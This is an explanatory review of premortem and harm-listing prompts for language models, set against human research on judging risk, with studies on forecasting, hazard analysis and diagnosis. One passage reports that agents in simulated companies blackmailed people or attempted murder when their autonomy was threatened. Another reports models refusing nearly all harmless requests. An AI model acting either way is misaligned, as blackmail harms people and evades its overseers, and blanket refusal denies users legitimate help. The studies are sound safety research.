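A list of dangers can also mislead by what it omits. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this with a fault tree, a branching diagram that engineers use to map a failure's possible causes. Their tree for a car that would not start had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated the share of failures in each branch.

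People who saw the full tree put 8% of failures under "all other problems". A second group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Going by the first group's estimates, moving those failures into "all other problems" should have raised its share to 47%, but the second group put it at 14%. When the researchers instead removed the battery, the fuel system and other engine faults, the share should have been 61%, but people put it at 23%. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing.

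These participants had some reason to judge as they did, because people may assume that a professional-looking diagram includes the main causes. A person reading a model's list of ten ways a deletion could go wrong may make the same assumption, with less justification if the model tends to leave out rare disasters. If the list omits the loss of the last remaining copy, the reader may feel safer than with no list at all. Adding "other problems" at the end is unlikely to fix this, since the fault trees already had such a branch.

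### Naming a danger makes it seem likelier

Spelling out the missing causes has its own cost. Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed support theory, which holds that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of $A$ as opposed to $B$ is

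$$P(A,B)=\frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)},$$

where $s$ is the support. If $A$ consists of two separate possibilities, $A_1$ and $A_2$, then naming them gives at least as much support as the general description:

$$s(A)\le s(A_1)+s(A_2).$$

Suppose "the deletion causes trouble" has a support of 1 and "it causes no trouble" has 9, so a person puts the chance of trouble at 10%. If the trouble is instead described as losing the last copy, breaking a program or causing some other problem, with supports of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the total support for trouble is 1.6. The judged chance rises to 1.6/10.6, or about 15%, even though nothing about the directory has changed.

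In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death had a given cause. They estimated 58% for natural causes as a single category, but their separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53% when the students judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately.

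Splitting up the categories of natural and unnatural causes of death raised the estimates for both. More than nine in ten deaths in the United States are natural, so the estimate for natural causes moved closer to the truth, while the estimate for unnatural causes moved much further from it. Splitting therefore helps when people underestimate a danger and hurts when they already overestimate it. Similarly, a list of possible failures could correct a reader who had never thought about backups, but it could also make a safe deletion look reckless.

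Imagining an outcome can have a similar effect even without a list. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978) asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. People then rated the victory they had imagined as more likely, although they had learned nothing new about the voters. Some of the drop in confidence after a premortem could come from this effect rather than from weaknesses people found in the plan. Keysor and colleagues' results are slight evidence against that explanation, because imagining success did not make students significantly more confident than the control group. But the study had only 53 students in three groups, so it could easily have missed a modest increase.

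Trying to list many ways to fail can make people more confident of success. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, asked 227 psychology students to rate their likelihood of success on a real exam, using an 11-point scale. Most of the students first had to list three or twelve ways they might do well or badly. Those asked for twelve managed about ten, and found the task much harder than those asked for three. Four weeks before the exam, students who listed three ways to fail rated their likelihood of success at 6.9, compared with 8.2 for students who listed nothing. Minutes before the exam, students who tried to list twelve ways to fail rated it at 8.0, compared with 7.0 for students who listed nothing.

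Sanna and Schwarz attribute this to how hard the reasons were to find. A student who struggles to think of a tenth way to fail may conclude that failure is unlikely. The same thing happened with study plans, which the researchers could compare with reports from classmates about to sit the exam. They combined how early students expected to finish studying and how long they expected to study into a single figure in days. Four weeks before the exam, students who made no list averaged 4.4, while the classmates about to sit it reported only 0.3. The average prediction was 1.1 among students who listed three ways to fail and 4.5 among those who listed twelve.

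This seems to contradict support theory, but Tversky and Koehler gave people the possibilities, while Sanna and Schwarz had people think of their own. Someone who reads ten dangers written by a model does not have to struggle to think of the tenth, so the list will probably make the action seem riskier.

### What a team has that a single model lacks

Klein designed the premortem for people who keep their doubts to themselves. At a workshop in 2022, he asked the audience for comments on the agenda and got none. McDermott, who was there, recalls that hands shot up when Klein asked who had silently questioned it. In Klein's procedure, the leader first announces that the project has failed, so criticism no longer looks disloyal. People then write down reasons for the failure independently before anyone reads one out.

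In one of his examples, a team was planning to give new computer algorithms to military air-campaign planners. During the premortem, a member who had been silent throughout the long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers then revealed that they already had a shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention. Team members already knew of both the problem and the solution, and the premortem got them to share what they knew without having to imagine an unlikely future.

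A single model has no colleagues to offend, but a chatbot that learned in training to please its users may similarly leave out criticism of their plans. A premortem prompt could draw out that criticism by asking for it directly. This is a guess based on an analogy with people, and only experiments on models can test it.

A premortem's effect on confidence does not seem to depend on working in a group. In a second experiment with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between people who did a premortem alone and people who did it in a group, though a sample this small could hide a moderate difference. This is some reason to expect that assuming failure would affect a single model's answers too. It doesn't show that one person would find as many of the torpedo project's black swans as a team would.

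Team members also know different things. An administrator who took part in the migration may remember that someone removed the original records. A model with no record of the migration can suggest that one took place, but it may suggest the same for every old directory. Asking one model for five premortems may produce five different stories, but all five draw on the same training and server description.

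## Experiments that ask language models to assume failure, list harms or name the worst case

Researchers have tried prompts close to all three kinds on language models, but mostly to make replies safer or forecasts more accurate. Only one of the main experiments, on weather warnings, counted both missed dangers and false alarms. The results show that wording alone can change how often a model raises an alarm and how bad a disaster it describes. They don't show whether assuming failure helps a model find dangers it would otherwise omit.

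### Describing the future as if it were past

A premortem prompt describes a planned action, such as a deletion, as already done and its failure as certain. When psychologists tested these two features separately in people, certainty about the outcome changed the explanations people gave, but placing the event in the past had little effect. Two studies have given language models prompts that place an event in the past without stating its outcome.

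In *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, Pham and Cunningham (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, about events of 2022. They asked each question 100 times, either directly or by requesting a story set after the event in which a character mentions the result. In one story, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve gives a speech in October 2022 and reads out the past year's monthly inflation and unemployment figures. GPT-4's stories had the correct Oscar winner for best actor every time and for best actress 42% of the time, but they did not get best picture right. Answers to direct questions about the Oscars were often less accurate than random guesses.

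Some of the advantage of asking for a story came from avoiding refusals. ChatGPT refused direct requests for the economic figures, and Pham and Cunningham suspect OpenAI had discouraged it from making predictions. The choice of storyteller also mattered. The chairman's inflation figures were close to consumers' expectations in a well-known survey, while an anonymous professor's were rarely right. Mentioning Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a true and relevant fact, made the chairman's figures less accurate.

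A later test had the opposite result. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 newer models the same news summaries and either asked a direct question or requested a script of a conversation between two famous forecasters, set on the day the answer became known. Lu used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Asking for a script worsened the scores of 11 of the 12 models. OpenAI's o3, the best of them on direct questions, went from 0.135 to 0.199.

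Lu's result weakens the case that the past tense alone improves forecasts, at least for models that answer direct questions. Other stories set in the future might still help, because Lu's prompt described the two forecasters as never wrong, which may have encouraged overconfident answers.

Lu included that insistence because the models sometimes wrote a scene in which the forecasters sighed over a failed prediction. Apparently, a model can write a bad outcome because things often go wrong in stories. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) raised a related concern after informal trials with GPT-3.5, which seemed to write about the future as someone living today would, even when told not to. The paper tentatively suggested that the model treated text about the future as fiction. If so, a model's account of a deletion that ends in disaster may draw on fiction as well as on its information about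 backups.

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, came closer to a real premortem. They tested 38 prompts on four models, using 100 yes-or-no questions about events in 2024. Their premortem prompt asked the model to imagine that it was a year later and the event had definitely happened, and to explain why. The model then did the same assuming the event had not happened, before giving a probability. This improved the Brier score by 0.008 over a bare request for a probability, a difference that chance could easily explain. The average forecast was 46.9% with the premortem prompt and 45.3% with the bare request.

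Another of the 38 prompts asked the model to imagine scenarios in which the event "does or does not occur", without assuming either. It improved the score by 0.007, so imagining an outcome worked as well as assuming it. This is the closest available comparison between "it failed, why?" and "what could go wrong?", but it is a rough one. The premortem prompt assumed success as well as failure, which may have cancelled out any push towards predicting disaster. The Brier score also doesn't measure the reasons a model gives, so a prompt could bring up a lost backup every time and leave the score unchanged.

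No known study directly compares asking a language model why a plan might fail with asking it to assume the plan has failed and explain why. People give about 30% more reasons when they treat an event as certain, but it is not known whether models do the same or whether the extra reasons are real dangers.

### Listing harms before replying

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *InvThink*, tested failure enumeration in more depth. They call their method premortem reasoning, but the prompt never states that anything has gone wrong. Before replying to a user, the model lists specific ways the request could lead to an unsafe, incorrect, unethical or harmful answer. It then explains the consequences of each harm, sets constraints to prevent it, and writes a reply that follows those constraints. If a user asked how to free up a full disk, the harm might be advice that leads the user to delete the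 only copy of a file. The consequence would be permanent loss, and the constraint would be to recommend checking for another copy first.

Kim and colleagues compared this prompt with four others on three small open models. Of the other prompts, one gave no special instructions, one asked for step-by-step reasoning, one had the model explore several lines of reasoning and choose among them, and one just told the model to be safe. The main test was TRIDENT, a set of 2,652 harmful requests that would breach professional ethics in finance, law or medicine. Three language models rated how harmful each reply was on a scale from 1 to 5.

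| Prompt | Mean harmfulness on TRIDENT |
|---|---|
| No special instructions | 3.22 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 3.21 |
| Several lines of reasoning | 3.31 |
| Plain safety instruction | 2.62 |
| Harms, consequences and constraints | 2.19 |

Longer reasoning alone made no difference, so the improvement must have come from what the model reasoned about. A reminder to be safe accounted for more than half of the improvement, and the three steps accounted for the rest.

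The benefit of listing harms varied among the larger commercial models of 2025. On a scale where higher is safer, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75% with the harm-listing prompt and 68% with the safety instruction. o3 and GPT-5 each scored almost the same with the harm-listing prompt, the safety instruction and step-by-step reasoning. Newer models may already consider harms without being asked to list them.

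These scores measure the safety of the reply. Kim and colleagues did not check whether the listed harms were real or how many the lists left out, so the experiment does not measure the lists' precision or recall. Because every TRIDENT request is harmful, a model can score well by listing one vague harm and refusing to help.

A second test came closer to predicting the consequences of an action. Models acted as agents in simulated companies, where they faced a conflict of goals or a threat to their autonomy and could respond by harming someone. The harm-listing prompt reduced blackmail by 90% and attempted murder by 44% on average. However, blackmail and murder are obvious harms to anyone who stops to consider them, so the experiment did not test whether the agents foresaw less obvious problems, such as a forgotten migration.

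One of the paper's examples shows how a harm list can fail. A user asked Qwen3-8B, one of the small models, for a strong chemical reaction using things from the kitchen. Given only a list of harms, the model still described a household mixture that gives off toxic gas, though it warned the user never to try it. When the list also spelled out the consequences, such as toxic fumes and explosions, the model suggested baking soda and vinegar. The first item on the list was "Enabling Dangerous Experiments", which would fit almost any question about chemistry. This is a single example, but it suggests a model can name a danger in general terms without applying it to the case at hand.

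Longer lists did not always improve the final reply. Kim and colleagues asked models of different sizes for between one and eleven lines of harm-based reasoning. The smallest model barely improved, mid-sized models improved up to about seven lines, and the largest models' scores peaked and then slipped slightly. Kim and colleagues suggest that too many considerations may contradict one another. But if the goal is to find a rare disaster, the quality of the final reply is the wrong reason to stop listing harms. The eleventh item could be a disaster that the earlier ones missed, such as a lost backup, even if the reply that follows is slightly worse.

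### Harm lists compared with lists of goals

Kim and colleagues tested whether the models became safer because their preparation focused on failure, or whether any structured preparation would have worked. They trained two copies of Qwen-2.5-7B on the same 23,063 requests. One copy learned to list harms before replying, and the other learned to list positive goals, in lists of matching structure and length.

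Both copies gave only safe replies on TRIDENT, though the copy that listed goals had a slightly lower harmfulness score, 1.01 against 1.23. On XSTest, both refused all of the harmful requests, but they also refused 98% of the harmless ones, which only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

A model that refuses nearly everything will look safe whatever it lists beforehand, so the tie is weak evidence about the value of either kind of list. Kim and colleagues blame the training examples, which taught the models only to refuse. The result shows that a safety score can be misleading when the test contains no harmless cases, since both copies would have seemed close to perfect on TRIDENT alone.

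Kim and colleagues also trained another model, Qwen-3-8B, on harm lists and then with reinforcement learning, which gave higher rewards to replies that an automatic moderation tool rated as less risky. The trained model refused 36% of the harmless XSTest requests and 93% of the harmful ones. When they added a penalty for refusing requests that a safety judge considered safe, these rates fell to 32% and 92%. Because this was a different model, the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop from 98% came from reinforcement learning.

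If refusals count as warnings, the ratio of recall to the false-alarm rate is 1.02 for the two copies that refused almost everything, 2.6 for the model with reinforcement learning and 2.9 with the penalty. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than three warnings in 1,000 would be real even at the highest of these ratios. The share of real warnings is probably higher in everyday use, because the harmless requests in XSTest are written to sound alarming, unlike most requests.

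Kim and colleagues do not report a refusal rate for the prompt-only version, which is the one most people could apply to a proposed deletion. Its score of 2.19 could come from better replies, more refusals or both.

### Whether a list makes the model overstate the risk

Even a list of only real dangers can mislead if writing it raises the model's estimate of the overall risk. People judge a possibility more likely when its parts are named, an effect called unpacking. We know of no direct test of unpacking in a language model. A researcher could run one by asking a model how likely a deletion is to cause trouble, with and without a list of possible troubles first, and comparing the answers.

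*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tests whether the percentages that 19 models attach to each pair of opposite words, such as "likely" and "unlikely", add up to 100. The paper notes the resemblance to unpacking, but the experiment concerns vocabulary and doesn't divide any event into parts.

Whether to expect the effect in models depends partly on what causes it in people. Tversky and Koehler thought that naming the parts draws attention to them. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) instead attributes such biases to random noise in people's judgments, and noise could affect a model too.

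To see how noise can produce unpacking, suppose that someone estimates a probability by counting cases and misreads each case with probability $d$. An event with true probability $p$ then receives an average estimate of

$$(1-d)\,p+d\,(1-p).$$

With $d$ = 1%, a 0.5% chance of losing the customer records becomes an estimate of about 1.5%. Splitting the same 0.5% into ten separate ways of losing the records, each with a probability of 0.05%, and asking about them one at a time gives an estimate of about 1.05% for each. The total is 10.5%, seven times the estimate from the single question. Each item adds its own error, and for rare events nearly all the errors are upward because an estimate can't fall below zero.

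Some evidence suggests that models' answers behave like noisy human ones. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models' probability estimates break the rules of probability in ways that resemble people's errors. When the researchers repeated a question, the answers varied most for mid-range probabilities and least near 0 and 100%, as one of the noise-based theories predicts. These results make an unpacking effect in models plausible but don't demonstrate it.

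Asking for all the probabilities at once may reduce the problem. In a test described in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025), a Gemma model reasoned about a dice event and its opposite in the same prompt before giving both probabilities. These almost always added up to one and were more accurate than answers to separate questions. The test introduced the pairing and the reasoning together, so it doesn't show which helped. It also used dice, whose probabilities a model can calculate, unlike those for the history of an old directory.

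After a model lists ten possible failures, a user could ask it to assign percentages to each failure and to "nothing goes wrong", with the total adding up to 100. This would prevent small errors in the ten estimates from adding up unnoticed. The percentages could still be wrong, since the model could give too little to the harmless outcome when it is only one of eleven options.

Another option is to ask in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur. This was the most accurate of the 38 prompts Schoenegger and colleagues tested, but it improved the Brier score by only 0.014, which was small enough to be chance. The least accurate prompt had the model propose five candidate answers, evaluate them and select one. It worsened the score by 0.033, which was too much to attribute to chance. Those candidates were forecasts rather than failures, but the result is a reason to test whether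 listing failures and then judging them works before relying on it.

### Giving the model a way to report no danger

When the directory is full of junk, the question "What is the most severe outcome that could plausibly follow?" has no obvious answer, and a model may name something bad simply because the question requires it. Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, tested how much it helps to tell a model what to do in the harmless case.

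The test used an assistant, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that advises people on preparing for severe weather. Fadurudeen recorded official US weather alerts, then replayed 69 alert cases and 32 cases with no active alert through the assistant. For each case, the assistant named the main concern and graded its severity as none, minor, moderate, severe or extreme.

With a neutral prompt and access to the alerts, the assistant gave no false reassurance in the 69 alert cases, meaning it never denied the alert or described the situation as free of danger. But it graded 28 of the 32 quiet cases as at least minor, a false-alarm rate of 87.5%. Fadurudeen then added one sentence telling the model to say plainly and briefly if there were no active alerts and not to invent urgency. The false-alarm rate fell to 31.3% (10 of 32).

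The assistant's full prompt, which included the sentence among other instructions, produced no false alarms. When Fadurudeen removed the sentence, only one false alarm appeared, so something else in the prompt had much the same effect.

A sentence like this could also suppress real warnings. Fadurudeen found no significant increase in false reassurance after adding it, but this check relied on an automatic text search. In the main experiment, the same kind of search had found only 4 of the 57 false reassurances that Fadurudeen identified by hand. The evidence that false alarms fell is therefore much stronger than the evidence that recall did not drop. Also, none of the alerts were in the "extreme" category, where a missed warning would matter most.

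Of the 28 original false alarms, 27 were graded "minor", so the neutral prompt's false-alarm rate falls to 3.1% if only "moderate" or worse counts as an alarm. Raising the threshold removed more false alarms than the extra sentence did. A higher threshold is harder to use with a worst-case prompt, because the prompt asks for the most severe outcome in every case. The user then can't tell a mild concern from a serious one by the severity of the answer.

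Wording helped much less when the model couldn't see the alerts. With the neutral prompt, it gave false reassurance in 26 of the 69 alert cases and false alarms in 31 of the 32 quiet ones. When Fadurudeen also told it to disclose that it couldn't see live alerts, it gave false reassurance in 31 alert cases, a difference that could be chance.

This is a small study of one assistant, and Fadurudeen both built the assistant and labelled the answers alone. Still, it suggests that adding "If nothing severe could plausibly follow, say so" to a worst-case prompt is a simple change worth trying. It also suggests giving the model the company's backup records before working much on the wording. No published study has tested either change on deletions.

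### Where the severity of a worst case comes from

Soleimani (2026), in *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline*, found that the severity of a model's worst-case scenario can depend mostly on the prompt. The study had GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, write severe economic scenarios for the G7 economies. Banks use scenarios like these in stress tests, which estimate how much an investment portfolio would lose in a crisis.

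Each of the 30 prompts described a type of crisis and gave a rough range for how far economic growth should fall below the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast. The ranges had three levels, called contained, severe and systemic. The model's average shortfalls were 2.0, 4.0 and 6.3 percentage points respectively, each within 0.2 points of the middle of its range, even though the prompts told the model not to default to the middle. When Soleimani removed the ranges, the average recession became 1.6 points milder.

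The country mattered much less than the prompt. The model generated fairly similar recessions for all seven economies, with average growth between about −2% and −3%. Most of the apparent differences in severity came from the IMF forecasts that Soleimani subtracted. The ten scenarios that did the most damage to the main test portfolio covered five countries, but all came from one prompt, about a crisis spreading from emerging markets.

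A second model, the smaller and older Llama-3.1-8B, followed the ranges less closely. This is not evidence of better judgment, because in 90% of its scenarios the stated change in the economy contradicted the figures given just before it.

The similarity between countries suggests that ranking actions by their worst cases may not work well. If a worst-case prompt produces a company-ending loss of data for every old directory, its answers won't separate the dangerous directories from the harmless ones. Changing "plausibly" to "conceivably" in the prompt might make every answer more severe without adding any information about the files.

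The tone of an answer is also a poor guide to the size of the loss it describes. Soleimani used another language model to rate how severe each written explanation sounded, then compared the ratings with the size of the recession. For GPT-5.6-luna, the correlation was in the expected direction but only about 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match. Nobody had checked the rating model against expert opinion, so inaccurate ratings may partly explain the weak correlation.

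Individual scenarios also varied between runs. When Soleimani repeated the experiment with identical prompts, only 54% of the growth figures were exactly the same, although the averages hardly changed. Someone who asks once for the worst case therefore gets one of several answers the model could have given.

Soleimani recommends that people set the severity themselves and ask the model how a crisis that severe could unfold. For the full disk, the prompt would become "Explain how deleting this directory could permanently destroy customer records." The answer might mention a migration that moved the originals, which the user can check. Like a premortem prompt, this one assumes the disaster, but the user also has to think of customer records first. A standard list of severe losses, such as permanent data loss, exposure of private information and a long outage, would partly solve that problem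 but would miss any disaster not on the list.

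## Model-written hazard lists compared with expert analyses and known outcomes

Measuring recall requires a list of real dangers to count against, which Kim and colleagues did not have for the harms their models named.

Researchers have compared model-written lists with three kinds of reference. The first is hazard analyses that experts wrote for real systems. The second is incident records, which prove that a danger was real but omit disasters that nearly happened. The third is cases with a known answer, such as patients whose illness doctors later confirmed.

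### How engineers list hazards

Engineers often list hazards with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which they go through a system part by part and work out how each part could fail and what would follow. On the server with the full disk, one part is the nightly backup job. The job could fail by skipping the directory "export_old" after someone renames it, which would leave that directory with the only copy of the records.

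System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the losses and traces them through the system's control loops, meaning the commands that people and programs give and the feedback they receive. After naming the losses and hazards and drawing the loops, the analyst asks how each command could be unsafe, then what could cause that. There are four possibilities for every command. For the agent's command to delete the directory, they are:

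- The agent does not delete it, and the disk stays full.
- The agent deletes it, and it held the last copy.
- The agent deletes it too early, before an engineer has finished copying the files elsewhere.
- The deletion stops partway, leaving an archive that looks complete but is not.

STPA can identify losses that occur without any component failing. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* that most accidents in complex software-based systems start with unsafe interactions between parts that work as designed. For example, records can be lost even when the delete command runs correctly and the backup job follows its settings.

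Both methods enumerate failures by asking a fixed set of questions, which takes a lot of work. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate that a system with five components and 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe commands and 320 scenarios. Because of this workload, engineers have tried giving the job to language models. Raeisdanaei and colleagues expect STPA to suit models better than FMEA because it is more systematic, but they tested only STPA.

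### Matching hazards to losses

Raeisdanaei and colleagues took 75 hazard-loss pairs from five examples in the STPA Handbook, the method's standard text. They asked GPT-4o whether the hazard and loss in each pair should be linked, and compared its answers with the Handbook's own links. The last column is calculated from the percentages they report.

| System | Pairs | Precision | Recall | Wrong links |
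|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power plant | 16 | 78.6% | 100% | 3 |
| Aircraft | 14 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Radiation therapy | 16 | 50% | 100% | 4 |
| Military aviation | 21 | 90.4% | 100% | 2 |
| Automotive | 8 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The model found every link, but for military aviation the figures imply that it linked all 21 pairs, which requires no judgment. For radiation therapy it linked eight pairs, only four of which the Handbook also linked. Its false-alarm rate for radiation therapy was 4 in 12, lower than the 3 in 5 for the nuclear plant. Despite this, its precision was lower for radiation therapy because fewer of those pairs were real links.

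Some of the links counted as wrong may be correct links that the Handbook omits. For example, the Handbook does not connect the hazard that "a nonpatient is unnecessarily exposed to radiation" with the loss of injury to a patient or nonpatient. Raeisdanaei and colleagues argue that it should, and counting that pair as correct would raise precision for radiation therapy from 50% to 63%. But they describe looking for Handbook errors only among the links counted as wrong. If both the model and the Handbook missed a link, it would not have been counted, and recall would have stayed at 100%.

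The task was also easier than finding hazards, because the model received both halves of each pair. In a separate test, it wrote 50 unsafe commands and 50 loss scenarios, mainly for an aircraft braking system. Annotators familiar with STPA judged 78% of the commands and 98% of the scenarios correct and useful. They may have been lenient, since they accepted all 22 scenarios that concerned hazards from other systems mentioned in the prompt, such as a satellite failing to collect data. The test did not measure how many expert-identified hazards the model missed. Raeisdanaei and colleagues report that earlier evaluations found about half or fewer of such outputs correct.

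### Longer lists and missing context

Tetteh and colleagues tried to make it harder for a model to omit hazards. Their software creates a blank entry for each of the four possibilities for every command, and the model must fill it in or explain why it does not apply. The model can still leave out a command. They tested models from five companies on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. Claude Sonnet 4 listed an average of 183 unsafe commands per system, and GPT-4o listed 45.

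Without an expert list, nobody can tell whether the 183 included more real hazards or more versions of the same ones. The count also changed with the wording of the input. When the software analysed itself from descriptions of 66, 227 and 490 words that named the same components, it listed 60, 48 and 80 unsafe commands.

Tetteh and colleagues also used a keyword search and a GPT-4o judge to check whether the software's analyses of itself covered 29 safety principles. The two methods agreed only moderately (0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). No safety engineer scored the same analyses, so we can't tell which method was more accurate.

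*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the output of nine models with 3,000 analyses by certified engineers in the car industry, all about a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't. The models described what could happen in a given traffic situation and then rated the risk. On a scale from 0 to 1, they usually scored above 0.9 for naming the people in danger, but never above 0.2 for matching the experts' chain of events. They often left out details such as a slippery road or poor visibility. In one example, the experts described a downhill road and the model described a straight one. The paper's summary of that situation mentions no slope, so the model may not have had the information it needed.

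The models' risk ratings were worse. The industry's scale runs from "QM", which requires no special safety measures, through A to D. When the prompt included three worked examples, the models gave QM to 14.9% of the cases that experts had rated A, B or C. When Wu and colleagues also asked them to write out their reasoning first, this rose to 41.0%. Overall accuracy can obscure these underratings. Qwen3.5-122B's accuracy rose from 24% to 53% with written reasoning, probably because many of the cases really are QM.

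### Hazards the experts missed

An item that only the model lists may be a false alarm or a hazard the experts overlooked. Suppose experts list ten hazards of a deletion and a model lists 20, eight of which match. Measured against the experts' list, the model's recall is 80% and its precision is 40%. If six of its other 12 items are also real, there are at least 16 real hazards, and the model found 14 of them. Its recall is then at most 88% and its precision is 70%, while the experts' recall is at most 63%.

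The overlap between the lists gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. The model found eight in ten of the experts' hazards. If it finds hazards independently of the experts, it should have found about the same share of all hazards. Its 14 real hazards then imply a total of 14/0.8 = 17.5, so one or two are missing from both lists. But both lists tend to include the obvious hazards, which makes this total too low, and the missing hazards are more likely to be rare.

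A model's additions can be valuable. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of African primary care, found that 94% of the model's responses added something to the clinician's diagnosis. One clinician had diagnosed only a runny nose in a 25-year-old woman, and the model identified signs of anaemia in her blood results. Scoring the model against the clinician's notes would count the anaemia as a false alarm. The model also left serious gaps in 1.6% of responses, such as not suggesting a pregnancy test for a woman with lower abdominal pain. The fairest way to score additions is to have experts judge every item without knowing who wrote it, as the panel did in the torpedo experiment.

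### Recorded incidents

In *LITMUS* (2026), Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues took 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI. They used a language model to rewrite each case as a description of a planned use, as if nothing had gone wrong yet. Incident databases don't record risks that do not apply, so the team had ChatGPT write 120 pairs of a use and a risk that does not apply to it. One example pairs unfair discrimination with a car system that changes lanes only when its sensors report enough room.

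The researchers compared GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with their own system, which searches the web for evidence for and against each risk. They also tried two wordings, one stating that the risk applied and the other that it did not.

| Method | Wording | Incidents caught (of 200) | False alarms (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | "is a risk" | 199 | 32 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | "is not a risk" | 200 | 55 |
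| Web evidence | "is a risk" | 196 | 33 |
| Web evidence | "is not a risk" | 177 | 11 |

Without web evidence, the model missed almost no incidents but flagged between a quarter and a half of the harmless pairs. Searching for evidence helped only with the negative wording, where the model raised far fewer false alarms but missed 23 incidents. If one pair in 20 were a real risk, precision with that wording would be 34% with web evidence and 10% without it. False alarms could be more common in real use, because ChatGPT wrote the harmless pairs to be unrelated to the risk.

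In one of the missed incidents, the American property company Zillow closed its home-buying business after its price predictions proved inaccurate. The search found research describing accurate house-price models and counted it as evidence against the risk. The system also treats a lack of evidence as a reason to reject a risk. That is a poor rule for unprecedented disasters, which Tirupathi and colleagues acknowledge may be the most important to flag.

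Incident records also need sorting before anyone can compare hazard lists with them. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used an automatic classifier to sort reports into security risks and found that the classifier's precision ranged from 13% to 93%, depending on the category.

### Dangerous diagnoses

Researchers can check whether a model gave the right warning when the answer is already known. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, gave five models readings from safety sensors. The models almost always noticed when one reading passed its limit, but gave no precautionary warning when several readings were just below their limits. The signs that a directory holds the last copy of some data may also look harmless individually.

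Most known-answer tests come from medicine, where doctors list the possible causes of a patient's symptoms (a differential diagnosis). Even an unlikely cause is "must-not-miss" if overlooking it could kill the patient. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model*, tested OpenAI's o1-preview on 18 teaching cases for which physicians had agreed on the must-not-miss diagnoses. Given only the initial information about each patient, the model named a median of 92% of these diagnoses. In a quarter of the cases, it named 62% or fewer. It did not do significantly better than GPT-4 or physicians.

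Other tests had worse results. Mass General Brigham reported in 2026 that the models it tested reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the information. But they failed to give an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time, according to TechTarget. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* notes that the models' reasoning was switched off, which may explain part of the difference from o1-preview.

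Models also tend to favour ordinary explanations when they have little information. In *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage*, both models leaned towards common diseases when given only the patient's main complaint. They did poorly on multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that can first appear as ordinary back pain.

Asking a model for a longer list of diagnoses helps at first, but the benefit shrinks as the list grows. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, asking for three diagnoses from a brain scan report instead of one raised recall from 89.6% to 99.0%. *ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis Lists for Complex Case–Derived Clinical Vignettes* reports that ChatGPT-4 put the right diagnosis first in 31 of 52 cases, in the top five in 42 and in the top ten in 43. The last five places added about 260 suggestions but only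 one correct diagnosis. Narrowing a list can also lose the right answer. In *Harnessing the open access version of ChatGPT for enhanced clinical opinions*, ChatGPT-3.5 listed the right diagnosis in 17 of 40 cases, but in six of those it chose a different one when asked for the most likely. These studies counted correct diagnoses of any severity, so finding a rare and dangerous one might still require a long list.

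van Zanten, Boel and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Decision-Making of Artificial Intelligence vs Medical Professionals in Patients With Syncope*, measured the cost of long lists using referral letters for patients who had fainted. An expert committee settled the diagnoses after 18 months of follow-up. GPT-4o listed an average of 4.0 diagnoses and included the right one in 75.9% of cases, while physicians listed 1.5 and included it in 48.6%. A score that gave one point for including the right diagnosis and subtracted a quarter for each wrong one averaged −0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.23 for physicians.

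That penalty is too harsh for dangerous diagnoses, because a list with one correct entry and four wrong ones scores zero, the same as an empty list. The order of the list may matter more. GPT-4o put a usually harmless reflex first for three of the four patients whose fainting came from a heart problem. It put a heart problem first for seven patients and was wrong about six of them. Physicians were similarly imprecise, and 81 of their 97 heart diagnoses were wrong.

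*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) recommends judging a list of possible diagnoses by the information available at the time and deciding in advance which dangerous conditions it should include. By that standard, suspecting a heart problem could be sensible even if the patient turned out to be healthy.

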